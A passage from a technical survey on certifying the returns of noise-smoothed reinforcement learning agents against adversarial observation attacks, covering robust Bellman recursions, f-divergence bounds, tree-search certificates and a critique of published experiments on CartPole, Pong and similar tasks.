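$$W(s)=\min_{q:\,D_f(q\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s))\le\rho}\ \sum_a q(a)\,Q_W(s,a).$$

This is the earlier convex program with actions in place of episodes and action values in place of returns, so the same dual solves it. For total variation, the worst case again moves probability ρ from the best actions to the worst.

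Since $W$ appears on both sides of the equation, we start with a guess for every state and apply the equation repeatedly. Each sweep over the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it at least a hundredfold. If rewards are never negative and we start from zero, the guesses rise towards the solution and never exceed it, so we can stop after any sweep and still have a valid certificate.

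The result also covers attackers who adapt. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, finding the best attack is a Markov decision process whose actions are the false readings. Neither memory nor randomness helps the attacker, provided that the policy has no memory and the budget renews at every step. Their recursion minimises directly over the readings in $U(s)$, which gives the exact worst case. However, it requires a search through the network at every state, which the divergence ball avoids. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead alternates between training an attacker and training the agent against it, which gives no certificate.

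Suppose an agent earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, so its clean value is 100. All we know is that an attack can shift its action distribution by a total variation of 1% at each step. In the worst case, the shifted probability goes to a fatal action that earns nothing and ends all later reward. The recursion becomes

$$W=0.99\,(1+0.99\,W),\qquad W=\frac{0.99}{1-0.9801}\approx49.7 .$$

The linear bound for non-negative rewards subtracts $0.01/(1-0.99)^2=100$ and certifies nothing.

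For a general shift ρ, the recursion gives a loss of

$$\frac{\rho}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\rho)},$$

and the linear bound leaves out the term γρ. That term accounts for the fact that the agent can fail only once. The table compares the certified values.

| Shift per step | Recursion | Linear bound, constant 10,000 | Linear bound, constant 19,802 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 90.0 | 80.2 |
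| 0.5% | 66.6 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 49.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |

### Rare mistakes and long tasks

Total variation gives a loose bound at each state when failures are rare, as it does for whole episodes. Suppose the smoothed policy takes the fatal action once in 10,000 steps without an attack, which gives a clean value of 99.0. The attacker can perturb each reading by $0.025\sigma$, which makes the total variation just under 1%.

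| Bound at each state | Highest probability of the fatal action | Certified value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.007% | 49.6 |
| KL | 0.044% | 95.8 |
| Chi-square | 0.035% | 96.6 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.011% | 98.9 |

The recursion repeats total variation's error at every step. If the exact noise distribution is known and there are only two actions, the Neyman-Pearson bound is the best choice and takes no more work.

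The same repeated error can make the recursion give a weaker certificate than a bound on whole episodes. In a CartPole-like task with 200 steps and no discounting, if an attack can move 1% of the action probability to immediate failure at each step, the recursion certifies a return of 85.7. If the shift comes from Gaussian noise in the readings, the equivalent budget for the whole episode is $0.35\sigma$, and the total variation bound on the whole episode certifies 171.9.

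The recursion does better in long tasks where mistakes have only local effects. Consider a task of 10,000 steps in which each correct action earns 1, each wrong action earns 0, and neither affects later steps. The policy is right 90% of the time, and the attacker can perturb each reading by $0.1\sigma$. With the Neyman-Pearson bound at each step, the recursion certifies a return of 8,813.

Sampled returns alone can certify almost nothing here, because the equivalent episode budget is $10\sigma$. Even if 10,000 sampled episodes all score close to 9,000, we can't rule out with 99% confidence a 0.04% chance of scoring 0, and a perturbation of $10\sigma$ could turn that chance into near certainty. The recursion rules this out because it uses the fact that one mistake loses one point. Kumar and colleagues' certificate could not use this kind of structure in the full game of Pong.

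### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers have long used a similar recursion for a different problem, in which the agent sees the true state but nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly. A robust Markov decision process allows any transition probabilities within a stated set, often an f-divergence ball around an estimate. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return.

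The recursion depends on an independence assumption called rectangularity. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) gives each state-action pair its own set of possible transition probabilities and shows that the main results of dynamic programming then carry over. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) also addresses sensitivity to estimation errors. In a weaker version of the assumption, the actions at one state share a budget, but different states remain independent. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022) point out in *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* that without any such structure, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy.

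An attacker with a fresh budget at each step satisfies the independence assumption, because an attack at one state doesn't change the attacker's options at the next. A budget for the whole episode violates it, since each attack reduces what is left for later steps. We can restore independence by adding the remaining budget $b$ to the state. If the attacker uses a perturbation of length $c$, the recursion continues from the next state with a remaining budget of $\sqrt{b^2-c^2}$. The resulting certificate uses both the episode budget and the rules of the task, but we have to solve the recursion for every combination of state and remaining budget.

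Algorithms for robust processes can also certify a fixed policy against false readings. By the data-processing inequality, if the action distribution shifts by at most ρ, so does the distribution of the reward and next state. But a ball of distributions over next states can include transitions that no action could cause. In CartPole, a total variation ball would include an upright pole falling in one step. The program over action distributions excludes such transitions, so its certificate is at least as high.

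Choosing the best policy is harder under observation attacks than in a robust process, because the attacker can hide the true state from the policy. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.99, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best policy without an attack has a value of 100 from every state, but an attack reduces it to 0. Choosing between the two actions by a coin flip gives 50 from every state, with or without an attack. Always taking the first action gives 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Certifying an already trained policy avoids this difficulty.

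### The cost of each update

For a fixed policy with $S$ states and $A$ actions, calculating the action values takes about $S^2A$ operations per sweep, with or without an attacker. For total variation, solving the small program at each state adds about $A\log A$ operations, mostly to sort the actions, so accounting for the attacker takes little extra computation.

Robust processes need more work because the uncertain distribution covers all the next states and the algorithm must also choose the policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found a method for KL balls with independent state-action pairs that has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. Ho and colleagues extended fast updates to several f-divergences when actions share a budget. Their method starts with a guess at the worst-case value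 of a state and calculates, for each action, the smallest divergence that would bring that action's value down to the guess. If the divergences add up to more than the budget, the guess is too low. The method halves the interval of possible values accordingly and repeats. It finds each divergence by solving a dual problem with two variables, or one for KL.

On random problems with 300 states and 300 actions, one KL update took 0.18 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for MOSEK, a commercial general-purpose solver. A chi-square update took 0.026 seconds instead of 1.9.

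*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) treats f-divergences and weighted norms in one framework and reports solution times often only a logarithmic factor above those for ordinary Markov decision processes. It also cites a 2024 proof that the two forms of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow a general recursion, unless the rewards have a special form. Faster algorithms are therefore unlikely to remove the independence assumption.

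Other recent work covers unknown or very large tasks. *ORVIT* (2025) learns robust policies while interacting with the environment, using KL and chi-square balls. It avoids total variation because the agent has little data about states it rarely visits in training, and these can become critical in deployment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives an algorithm for continuous states, and its estimate approaches the robust value with high probability.

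### What the recursion needs that sampling does not

To certify a return from sampled episodes, we only have to run the smoothed policy. The recursion also requires the transition probabilities, the rewards and the policy's action probabilities at every state that an attack could reach. Clean episodes may never visit some of these states, so even a large sample can lack this information.

If the state space is too large for a table, a neural network can estimate the values, but we then have to certify the estimates. Let $\hat W$ be any estimate, and let $T\hat W$ be the result of applying the recursion to it once. If $\hat W(s)\le T\hat W(s)$ at every state, then $\hat W$ is a valid lower bound. This holds because raising the values at the next states never lowers the result of the recursion, so applying it repeatedly moves the estimate up towards the solution.

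The check has to hold at every state. If $\hat W$ exceeds $T\hat W$ by up to ε somewhere, we must subtract $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from the estimate to make it valid, which is 10 points for an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.99. An ordinary value network has no guaranteed limit on this error, so inserting its output into the recursion gives an estimate of robustness, not a certificate.

### Certified actions in a deterministic task

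In some tasks, we can avoid value estimates by finding every action that an attacker could cause and following the consequences of each. Wu and colleagues do this in *CROP*, which also contains the Lipschitz bound on the average return. Their network outputs an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, and they average these values over Gaussian noise in the reading. The policy takes the action with the highest average. Because of the averaging, this policy needs many network evaluations per step, whereas the smoothed policies in the earlier certificates need only one.

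Let $m_1\ge m_2\ge\dots$ be the averaged action values at a state, rescaled so that the possible range runs from 0 to 1. No perturbation shorter than

$$r_1=\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(m_1)-\Phi^{-1}(m_2)\Big)$$

can change the chosen action. The proof again uses the limit of $1/\sigma$ on how fast $\Phi^{-1}(m)$ can change. The leading action can fall at that rate while the runner-up rises at the same rate, which is why the formula divides by two. Replacing $m_2$ with $m_{k+1}$ gives a radius $r_k$ within which the choice stays among the top $k$ actions.

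For example, suppose three actions have rescaled values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. An attacker limited to $0.29\sigma$ can't change which action the policy chooses. With a limit between $0.29\sigma$ and $0.68\sigma$, the attacker might make the policy choose the second action, but not the third. More noise makes the averaged values smoother, but it also brings them closer together, so the radius doesn't always grow with σ.

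The formula requires the range of the network's outputs, which nobody knows in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states and clip any output that falls outside that range. If the deployed policy clips its outputs the same way, a poor estimate may worsen the policy's choices but doesn't invalidate the radius.

In a deterministic environment, where a state and an action fully determine what happens next, a search can use these radii to certify a return. The search starts at the initial state and creates a branch for each action that the attacker might cause with a perturbation of at most ε per step. It repeats this at every new state until all the branches end. The certificate is the lowest return among them. To cover larger perturbations, the search keeps a queue of the radii at which new actions become possible, raises ε to the next one and explores only the new branches.

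This bound holds against an adaptive attacker, because the tree contains every sequence of actions that any attacker could cause. It also applies to the return of the actual run, whereas the earlier certificates cover an average. However, the tree can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 20 vulnerable steps produce about a million sequences. Wu and colleagues discard branches that can't affect the result and reuse calculations for repeated states, but reusing calculations helps only if different sequences often lead to the same state.

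In Pong, the search gave useful certificates only when the noise and perturbations were small. The radii rose and fell in a regular cycle. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could take account of the moments when the agent is confident, such as when the ball is flying towards the paddle.

No search is necessary if the attacker can't change any action. Zhang and colleagues verified every action of one Pong agent in their test episodes against changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel, which guaranteed its perfect score of 21. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they could verify only 47.5% of the actions, so they couldn't guarantee a return, even though the attacks they tried barely changed the score. They concluded that a certified return was impossible for most tasks. The tree search can still certify a return when some actions are vulnerable, if the environment is deterministic and the tree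 is small enough to explore.

Each radius is estimated from sampled noise, so the allowed probability of error has to be divided among the states. In a tree with 1,000 states, 99% overall confidence leaves each state a 0.001% chance of error. If transitions were random, the tree would need a branch for every possible outcome, and its lowest return would then reflect the unluckiest transitions as well as the worst attack.

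## What do the experiments show about tightness and cost?

Smoothed agents have useful certificates in CartPole and in a one-round game of Pong. The evidence that f-divergences make these certificates tighter is weak, because the reported improvement conflicts with the mathematics. The main drawback is the noise, which can lower the agent's return even without an attack. Computation is a much smaller burden, and nearly all of it comes from playing episodes.

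### Four tasks with an episode budget

Kumar and colleagues tested the threshold method on CartPole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, with an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode and 95% confidence. In Freeway, the agent crosses a busy road as often as it can in 250 steps. In Mountain Car, it has 999 steps to get a weak car up a hill. The return in Mountain Car and one-round Pong is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

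The agents for the three tasks with a fixed list of actions were deep Q-networks (DQN), trained by Q-learning. The Mountain Car agent chooses a continuous acceleration, so it was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose the action and another to estimate that action's value.

Kumar and colleagues attack the undefended agents by searching for a small perturbation that makes the agent take an action its own value estimates rate well below the best one. They stop searching as soon as the action changes and keep the rest of the budget for later. In CartPole and one-round Pong, this attack pushed the undefended agents' return below the level certified for smoothed agents under any attack. They don't claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

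The CartPole result depends partly on the choice of undefended agent. A single reading fully describes the cart and pole, but the main agent uses the last five, so it has 20 inputs instead of four. Without smoothing, this agent was much easier to attack than one that used a single reading, so smoothing looks more effective when the undefended agent uses five readings. At large attack budgets, the smoothed single-reading agent's certified return was still higher than the return of the undefended single-reading agent under attack.

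Kumar and colleagues tested on versions of the Atari games that randomly repeat some actions. The original games are deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to observation attacks. Training on Freeway was also unstable, so they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the one that did best in validation. The certificates are valid for those agents, but a single training run might produce a worse agent.

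### The improvement reported for ReCePS

Mu and colleagues tested ReCePS on CartPole, Freeway and Mountain Car, again with DQN and DDPG agents. For ℓ2 attacks, they used the hockey-stick divergence with a tuned factor and compared ReCePS with Kumar and colleagues' threshold method, raising the confidence level of both to 99%. They report higher certificates for ReCePS as the budget grows, especially on Freeway. The advantage shrinks as the noise increases.

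This improvement is hard to explain, because no single divergence can beat the threshold bound when the clean distribution is known exactly. This also holds with sampling error if the threshold method uses a confidence band and ReCePS uses Hoeffding's inequality. The band moves a small fraction of the probability from the best returns to the lowest possible one. This can raise the average in the hockey-stick program by at most that fraction times the range of the averaged function, which is exactly Hoeffding's margin. So on the same episodes and at the same confidence level, the threshold method certifies at least as much as ReCePS if it uses every distinct return as a threshold.

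One possible explanation is that the baseline used too few thresholds. Another is that the program took the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible one, which the theorem's wording allows. In that case, before the correction for sampling error, the certificate could never fall below the return of the worst sampled episode, however large the budget. If an agent's sampled returns all lay between 150 and 200, its certificate would stay above 150 while a valid one fell towards zero. ReCePS would appear to gain most at large budgets, and the gain would shrink with more noise because some very bad episodes would lower the sample minimum. Both patterns match the published results, but they don't prove that this happened. Repeating the CartPole experiment with a minimum of 0 would show whether it did.

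Mu and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrinks because noisier policies have more variable returns, which makes averages over simulations less accurate. This effect is probably small, since even with a standard deviation of 60 points, the average of 1,000 CartPole returns has a standard error of only 1.9. A simpler reason is that more noise reduces $B/\sigma$ at a fixed budget, and all the certificates approach the clean average as that ratio falls.

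### How high can a curve go with 10,000 episodes?

The sample size alone limits how high a return can be validly certified. Suppose a CartPole agent scores 200 in all 10,000 sampled episodes. At 99% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.046%, and in the worst possible task an attack could make those failures much more common. The middle column of the table gives the highest return that any method could certify from these scores alone. The last column gives the highest return that ReCePS could certify with Hoeffding's inequality and the best hockey-stick factor.

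| $B/\sigma$ | Highest possible certificate | ReCePS with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 176 |
| 2 | 181 | 113 |
| 3 | 125 | 40 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

We can use these limits to check published curves. The instructions for the ReCePS code include a noise level of σ = 0.2, at which an episode budget of 1 gives a ratio of 5. At that ratio, no certificate based only on 10,000 returns can exceed 9 points out of 200. At σ = 0.4, the ratio is 2.5 and the limit is 158. A CartPole curve above these limits must come from extra information about the task, a larger sample or an invalid step.

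### Results for ℓ1 attacks and changed actions

Mu and colleagues used total variation for ℓ1 attacks on observations. More noise made the agents more robust, but too much lowered their returns. Mu and colleagues show no competing certificate in these tests, although the threshold method covers an ℓ1 budget of the same size. The results therefore don't show whether total variation was a good choice.

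For attacks on actions, the CartPole agent took its worst action with a fixed probability in both training and testing. The tested attack replaces an action only when the agent's value estimates for the best and worst actions are far enough apart. Raising the agent's probability of taking its worst action improved both its certified robustness and its measured robustness under attack.

CartPole has only two actions, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that this kind of randomisation causes with three or more.

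### Most of the running time goes on episodes

On CartPole, Mu and colleagues report 0.016 seconds per budget for ReCePS and 0.039 seconds for the threshold method. On Freeway, both take about 0.03 seconds. Running 10,000 episodes would take far longer, so these times must cover only the calculation done afterwards.

Kumar and colleagues timed single episodes and training runs on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. The third column gives their episode times multiplied by 10,000.

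| Task | One episode | 10,000 episodes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, five readings | 0.13–0.20 s | 22–33 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One-round Pong | 0.38–0.46 s | 1.1–1.3 hours | 11.1 hours |
| Mountain Car | 0.67–0.91 s | 1.9–2.5 hours | 38 minutes |
| Freeway | 1.35–1.36 s | 3.8 hours | 14.2 hours |
| Full Pong | 3.8–4.7 s | 11–13 hours | 12.0 hours |

ReCePS saves 0.023 seconds per budget on CartPole, or about half a second for a 20-point curve. But its separate first round of 1,000 episodes would take two to three minutes on this hardware, so the faster calculation doesn't make the whole procedure faster. The difference in speed is not a good reason to choose either method.

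The same sample of returns can be used for every budget. A new noise level requires new episodes and, if the agent trains with noise, a new agent. Episodes are independent, so several machines can run them in parallel. Sampling would take much longer with a slow simulator or a physical robot.

### Comparing nine training methods

The certificate depends on how the agent was trained as well as on the smoothing method. Wu and colleagues used *CROP* to compare nine ways of training a Q-learning agent on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving task called Highway. The methods included standard training, training on noisy or attacked observations, two versions of Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and RadialRL, which trains the agent against an upper limit on the loss that an attack could cause. The attacker had an ℓ2 budget at each step.

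RadialRL had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and the penalty did best on Pong, particularly the version that uses network verification. As the noise level σ rose on Freeway, certificates improved steadily for RadialRL and both versions of the penalty, but hardly at all for standard training or for agents trained on noisy or attacked observations. Pong agents tolerated only a little noise, and a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited nearly all of them. The Freeway experiments used values up to 1.0 and higher.

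*CROP*'s bound on the median return was much tighter than its Lipschitz bound on the average, but it can be computed only up to a maximum perturbation that depends on the noise level. The stronger the attack, the lower the percentile of the clean returns that the bound uses, and a finite sample can't locate very low percentiles. For example, with 10,000 CartPole episodes of 200 steps and 99% confidence, the limit would be about $0.23\sigma$ per step.

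The tree search gave the tightest lower bounds. Over a wide range of perturbations, they equalled the return under an actual attack. The worst-case return lies between these two values, so we know it exactly when they are equal.

Some agents did equally well under attack but had very different certificates. The lower certificates could mean either that the attack missed a weakness or that the bound was loose.

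### Numbers from different experiments

The published curves can't be used to rank these methods, because the attackers have different budgets and the certificates cover different quantities and policies.

| Experiment | Attacker's limit | Certified quantity | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ℓ2, whole episode | Average return | One noise draw per step |
| Mu and colleagues, observations | ℓ2 or ℓ1, whole episode | Average return | One noise draw per step |
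| Mu and colleagues, actions | Number of changed actions | Average return | Random wrong actions |
| Wu and colleagues, sampled episodes | ℓ2, each step | Average or median return | One noise draw per step |
| Wu and colleagues, tree search | ℓ2, each step | Lowest return in a deterministic game | Action values averaged over noise |

Whether the attack budget applies to each reading or to the whole episode can change a certificate more than the choice of method does. The earlier CartPole agent scores 200 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. For this agent, the threshold bound certifies a return of 89 if the limit is $0.1\sigma$ on each of 200 readings, and 176 if $0.1\sigma$ is the budget for the whole episode.

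The choice between an average and a median can matter just as much. With an episode budget of σ, the same agent has a certified average return of 122 but a certified median return of 200.

Mu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the same type of budget and the same confidence level for both methods. A fair test would also use the same trained agent, sampled returns and lowest possible return for both. Their comparison with *CROP* is less direct because *CROP* starts from a limit on each step. They report that *CROP*'s Lipschitz certificate was much weaker and suggest that this may be because it focuses on individual steps. But *CROP*'s oversized Lipschitz constant would weaken the bound under either kind of budget.

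### The gap between certificates and attacks

Kumar and colleagues' attacks may have done little damage to smoothed agents because the attacker chose perturbations using the agent's value estimates averaged over 128 noise draws. At each step the agent acts on one fresh draw that the attacker can't predict, so a perturbation that gives a bad action the highest average value estimate may not make the agent take it. An attack that directly targets the action probabilities might do more damage, so the true worst-case return could be well below the measured returns.

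Testing a policy against a single attack can be misleading. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, four agents share an 8 × 8 grid, and each sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself. Without an attack, the unprotected policy got 95.8% of agents to their goals. The introduction reports that a one-step gradient attack, changing each input by up to 0.20, cut this to 2.5%. A separate test at the same limit used ten gradient steps and five random starts. More steps normally make an attack stronger, but success fell only to 72.5%. That test alone would have made the policy look fairly robust.

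The study's certificates were too weak to resolve this uncertainty. Each observation contains 75 numbers, so changing each by 0.20 produces an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.73. The best deployed policy had an average certified radius of 0.141, less than a tenth of that, and its certificates cover only single actions.

### The cost of noise without an attack

A certificate has to be compared with the original policy's return as well as with the smoothed policy's return under attack. If noise cuts the average return from 200 to 150, no certificate for the smoothed policy can exceed 150, even with an attack budget of zero. Those 50 points are lost even if the certificate is close to the return under the strongest attack.

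In the path-finding study, smoothing lowered the success rate without an attack even for the best robustly trained policy, from 95.0% to about 65%. The study's method takes the most common action over many noisy copies of the observation, whereas Kumar and colleagues' agents use one noisy copy and train with the noise, so the 30-point loss may not carry over to them. The result still shows that a policy can do well under many attacks and perform badly once smoothed.

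The researcher trained that policy on attacked observations, with an added term that rewards a larger certified radius. Without smoothing, its success rate averaged 94.8% across three training runs and 21 attacks of varying kind and strength, and was 77.5% in the worst case.

Training directly for a large radius could make a policy perform poorly. Two other versions applied the radius term after the main training, using episodes from another policy. They had the largest average radii, 0.183 and 0.207, but got only 59.2% and 57.5% of agents to their goals, even without smoothing or an attack. The study's explanation is that the new policies reached states the other policy had never visited. A certified return would have revealed the problem, because it is calculated from the policy's performance.

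The best amount of noise depends on the budget. Suppose one CartPole agent uses σ = 0.2 and scores 200 in 99% of episodes, while another uses σ = 0.4 and scores 200 in 90%. Both score 0 in their other episodes. At a budget of 0.1, the threshold bound certifies 193 for the first agent and 170 for the second. At a budget of 0.5, it certifies 86 for the first and 103 for the second. An engineer who doesn't know which attacks to expect can't choose between these agents from the certificates alone.

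All these experiments use small agents. The CartPole network has two hidden layers, and the Atari network in Kumar and colleagues' tests has three convolutional layers and takes four 84 × 84 pixel images as input. None of the agents is based on a language model, so we can learn little from these experiments about how much noise such an agent could tolerate, or how to measure a perturbation of its text.

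### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), writing mainly about classifiers in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate gives a distance from the input within which the prediction won't change, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is right or whether someone has already altered the input. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, the certificate may only guarantee that small changes won't turn the label back to cat.

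The same objection applies to a certified action. If an agent calculates a radius from a reading it has just received, and that reading is false, the radius measures how stable the agent's response to the false reading is. Certified returns mostly avoid this problem when engineers calculate them before deployment from episodes known to be clean, but they don't detect attacks during operation. If an attacker had tampered with the sampled episodes, the clean distribution would also be wrong.

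Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that gives the same answer with the same confidence for every input. Its predictions are certified for every input but are rarely right. An equivalent CartPole agent would always push left, so no false reading could change its action, but its certified return would be very low because the pole would soon fall.

Their warning about the range of attacks also applies to returns. A certificate for small changes in pixel values is unlikely to cover a rotated image, and it doesn't cover a backdoor planted in the network during training. People who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker is limited to the certified perturbation, but in a deployed system someone has to establish that limit.

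Publishing certificates can also help an attacker by showing which perturbations can't succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see them. For reinforcement learning, radii at individual states seem riskier to publish than a certified return. An attacker who knew the regular cycle of radii in Pong, for example, could save the perturbation budget for the moments when the radius is smallest. A certified return is a single number for the average return of an episode, so it doesn't reveal when those moments occur.
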